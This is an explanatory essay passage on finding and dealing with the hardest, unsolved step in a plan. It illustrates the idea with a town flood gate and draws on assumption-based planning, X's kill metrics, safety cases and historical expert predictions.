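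Planners rarely write down all their assumptions. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking at each choice in a plan and asking what must be true of the world for it to be right. A decision to favour attack over defence reveals more than a promise to train excellent soldiers, since no army would plan to train bad ones. The researchers found 23 assumptions in a proposed Army doctrine, eight of them unstated.

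The size of the pumps in the town's plan shows that the council has assumed the gate will close. The pumps can remove the river water that collects behind a closed gate, but could never keep up with the sea coming through an open one. The table shows how the council might sort this assumption and some others.

| Assumption | Does the plan fail without it? | Could it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The gate can close in a surge | Yes | Yes, nobody has tried |
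| Forecasters give six hours' warning | Yes | Yes, some storms change course |
| The pumps can keep up with the river | Yes | Unlikely, other towns use the same pumps |
| Residents hear the sirens | Not if the gate closes | Yes |

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls assumptions like the first two "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". He recommends showing the list to outsiders and telling them that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, because people enjoy adding something obvious that the planners left out.

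Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, taking an unreliable car to be repaired is shaping, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour whether you could borrow her car is hedging, because it prepares you for a breakdown. The town could shape its future by fitting shutters and stronger motors, and hedge by practising an evacuation and moving the hospital's generators upstairs.

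A signpost helps only if it appears early enough to act on. The council might measure how hard the motors work on days with unusually strong tides, but a gate that copes with 1 metre per second could still fail at 3. The first clear sign of trouble might be the surge itself. Dewar and colleagues therefore tell planners to compare the warning they expect with the time they need to act. If fitting stronger motors takes two years and forecasters give six hours' warning, the council can't wait for a signpost before starting the work.

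The oil company Shell had a more useful signpost in the 1980s, when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners worried that political reform in the Soviet Union might open Europe to cheap Soviet gas, so they watched for reformers who might come to power, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They also worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves at half their earlier price. Dewar and colleagues use the case to explain their own method, although Shell's planners were using different ones.

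The method can miss hard steps because it deals mainly with assumptions that future events could overturn, and the town's assumption about its gate may already be false. Planners who are sure the gate works will put it in the wrong row of the table. The method also needs a plan in which people have made difficult choices. Dewar and colleagues learned little when they tried it on a list of everything the Army would buy if it had unlimited money, because the list covered almost any future.

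Dewar and his colleagues write that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that watching one plan over time can't prove it either without a rival plan for comparison. Dewar's later book offers anecdotes. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming, and the market fell before the company had finished thinking about it. This suggests that the method can find unstated assumptions, but not that it leads to better results.

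### Start with the hardest part

Duke took the image of the monkey and the pedestal from Astro Teller, who runs X, a laboratory Google founded to attempt very ambitious inventions. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. He advises the team to spend no time on the pedestal until it knows whether the monkey can learn. He writes that some people will still build the pedestal first, because their boss will eventually ask for a progress report and they will want something to show.

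Hohne (2020) reports in *The Monkey, the Tiger Beetle and the Language of Innovation* that teams at X often mark their project's biggest risk with a picture of a monkey. Managers want most of a team's resources to go to that risk, and treat a lack of progress on it as a reason to end the project.

Teller's example is Foghorn, a project to make fuel by combining carbon dioxide from seawater with hydrogen. The chemistry worked, and a team that cared mainly about its prototype could have reported success. But the fuel also had to compete with petrol, and nobody knew how to make it cheaply enough.

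Kathy Hannun led a project to make fuel from seawater. In *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016), she explains that her team set a "kill metric" at the start, a target for the project that meant they would stop if they could not reach it. Drivers in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, were paying about $8 a gallon. The team allowed $3 for distribution, marketing and profit, which left $5 to make the fuel, and gave itself five years to reach that cost.

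The team spent about half its effort estimating costs. An engineer who had done this for oil refineries made sure the estimates included maintenance, labour and taxes. They stayed at around $8 to $16 a gallon, and Hannun ended the project after about two years instead of the full five. According to X, the main obstacles were the costs of extracting carbon dioxide and producing renewable hydrogen.

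Hannun had expected to recognise a fatal flaw easily, but found it hard because a breakthrough might always have been close. Agreeing on a number before anyone was attached to the project made the decision easier, though it was still a judgement about probabilities.

The gate is the unsolved step in the town's plan. Before spending £30 million on pumps and a control room, the council should have engineers build a model gate and try to close it in a fast current, which might cost £500,000. It should decide before the test what result would end the plan. A successful test would not prove that the real gate would work, since the model would reach only about level 5 on the technology readiness scale, but finding out that the model jams would save the council a great deal of money.

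The reasoning is sound whenever people can test the hard step early, but the evidence that the slogan itself improves results is thin because it comes from X's accounts of its own projects. Foghorn shows that a team can set a limit and keep to it. Nobody has compared X's teams with similar teams that began with the easy parts, or counted how many good ideas X gave up too soon.

### Write out the argument for safety

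British companies in industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil often have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, sets out the notation's rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

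The engineer writes the main claim in a box at the top and connects it to smaller claims below. The smaller claims, if all true, should establish the main one. Each line of argument should end in evidence, which the engineer puts in a circle. A hollow diamond under a claim means nobody has yet developed the argument for it. The rules also forbid loops, so a claim can't support itself, even indirectly.

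The town's safety case might begin like this:

- Main claim: the town is safe in a surge of up to 3 metres.
  - Forecasters will give six hours' warning. Evidence: their record over ten years.
  - Operators can close the gate in a surge. ◇ Undeveloped.
  - The closed gate can hold back the water. Evidence: calculations and a load test.
  - The pumps can remove the river water. Evidence: results from other towns.

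The diamond marks the hard step where every councillor can see it. But someone could easily replace it with a circle that contains the record of 120 successful monthly closings. That record would be genuine evidence for a different claim, that operators can close the gate in calm water. Reviewers have to compare the exact wording of each claim with the conditions its evidence comes from.

An engineer could also hide the step by writing "the gate will close" in an oval marked A, the symbol for an assumption. The rules allow this because they define an assumption as a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. He might also forget the claim altogether, leaving no symbol to notice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that omissions are harder to find than faults in what an engineer has drawn, and that a poor diagram can give a false impression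 of rigour. It advises projects to draw the argument early and use tests to replace assumptions with evidence as the work goes on.

Admitting that a step is unsolved helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was supposed to have dealt with such dangers. An official inquiry later found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", while presenting the job as finished. It also found that people had begun by assuming the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tries to correct this kind of bias by having engineers look for ways a system may be unsafe.

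There is more evidence for safety cases than for the other methods, but it is still weak. The most favourable evidence comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* reports evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But HSE was judging its own rules, and the industry had made many other changes since 1988, when a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

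In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), engineers told interviewers that safety cases helped people from different specialities discuss risks, but they also complained of poor software and too few experienced staff. Such interviews show that engineers find safety cases useful, but they don't establish whether the systems become safer.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the overall evidence for safety cases poor, although all three work on them. A fair test would be expensive, because a company would have to build similar systems with and without a safety case. Much of the relevant material is also secret. They say it is more useful to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in following detailed technical standards. Wilkinson, who defends safety cases against the American safety engineer Nancy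 Leveson, also accepts that rigorous evidence is lacking.

### When the accusation is wrong

A critic who looks for hard steps may see them where there are none. Yudkowsky's imaginary prosecutor at the Scopes trial makes this mistake when he demands to see the monkey that gave birth to a non-monkey. Over the past three million years or so, our ancestors' brains grew from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. If a generation is 20 years, the average increase was 0.006 cubic centimetres per generation, far less than the difference between two sisters' brains.

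One reader of the essay suggested asking the prosecutor what he means by a monkey. If his definition allows for animals in between, no birth had to cross from one kind to the other. If he insists on an exact boundary, some birth did cross it, but mother and child would have looked almost the same.

A fair critic asks for one step that makes some progress against the obstacle, even if that step can't overcome it alone. A biologist who answers with many small changes can meet this request, because each change in evolution adds something, which people can observe in living animals. The inventor of the reactionless drive gave an answer about his compensators that can sound similar, but no compensator could change the total momentum.

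The town's gate could be a case like this. The shutters cut the force from 36 times the normal level to 9. If operators start to close the gate an hour sooner, when the current is 2 metres per second instead of 3, the force falls to 4 times normal. Motors four times as strong could then just close it. A councillor who demanded a single change that solves the problem would reject all three, because none is enough alone.

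Critics can also mistake a difficult step for an impossible one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, firing charged particles at atoms, because almost all the particles missed. Soon afterwards the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more neutrons, and Enrico Fermi's team achieved one nine years later. Similarly, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them made their first powered flights in 1903.

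Rutherford had a good argument against one route to the goal, but he treated it as an argument against the goal itself. Critics can avoid this mistake by saying whether their objection covers every route, as one based on conservation of momentum does, or only the routes people have tried. People tend to forget the many impossible machines that experts were right to dismiss, so these stories don't show that experts are usually too pessimistic.

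Even a careful critic will raise many false alarms if hard steps are uncommon. Suppose 10 plans out of 100 contain one. A critic who spots 9 of the 10, but also wrongly objects to 18 of the other 90, will object to 27 plans and be right about only 9. A council that cancelled all 27 would lose two good plans for each bad one it stopped. It would do better to treat the objection as a reason to run the £500,000 test.

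### What to do about a hard step

If the test confirms that the gate can't close in a surge, the council can keep working on the gate before it pays for anything else. This makes sense while engineers are making measurable progress, such as getting the shutters to work in the laboratory, but less sense if they are only refining the control room.

Avoiding the hardest step may be easier than solving it. Duke recalls that Thomas Edison kept improving his direct-current electricity system, which could not send power far, while other inventors avoided the problem by using alternating current. The town could close its gate at low tide, when the current is weak, many hours before the surge arrives. River water collecting behind the gate at 20 cubic metres a second for ten hours would raise the level of a basin of one square kilometre by only 72 centimetres, even without pumps. The council would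 need earlier forecasts and would sometimes close the river for a storm that never came, but neither problem involves the force on the gate.

Hedging is worthwhile whatever else the council decides, as long as the hedge would work without the gate. An evacuation route across the low land wouldn't, because it would flood along with the houses if the gate failed. Dewar and colleagues add that a hedge can sometimes undermine the main plan, just as backing away from a wild animal may provoke an attack that standing still would have prevented. If the council announced that it was preparing for the gate to fail, voters might refuse to pay for better motors. The council therefore has reason to explain the hedge carefully, but people would still need a way out.

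The council could also turn its scheme into a conditional plan. It might ban building on the low land until the gate has closed in a current of 3 metres per second, and keep the land as fields if that hasn't happened within four years. Residents could hold the council to both the test and the deadline because they are specific. OpenAI has promised to hold back if its systems are not safe enough, but its promise doesn't include a figure like these.

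The remaining choice is to stop. Hannun thought that cheaper hydrogen or carbon capture might one day make seawater fuel practical, but that X was the wrong place for such early research, so her team published its results for others to use. If the gate fails its tests and no bypass works, the town can likewise give up the 500 houses. It would still have to protect the 20,000 people who already live there, so it would still need the evacuation plan.
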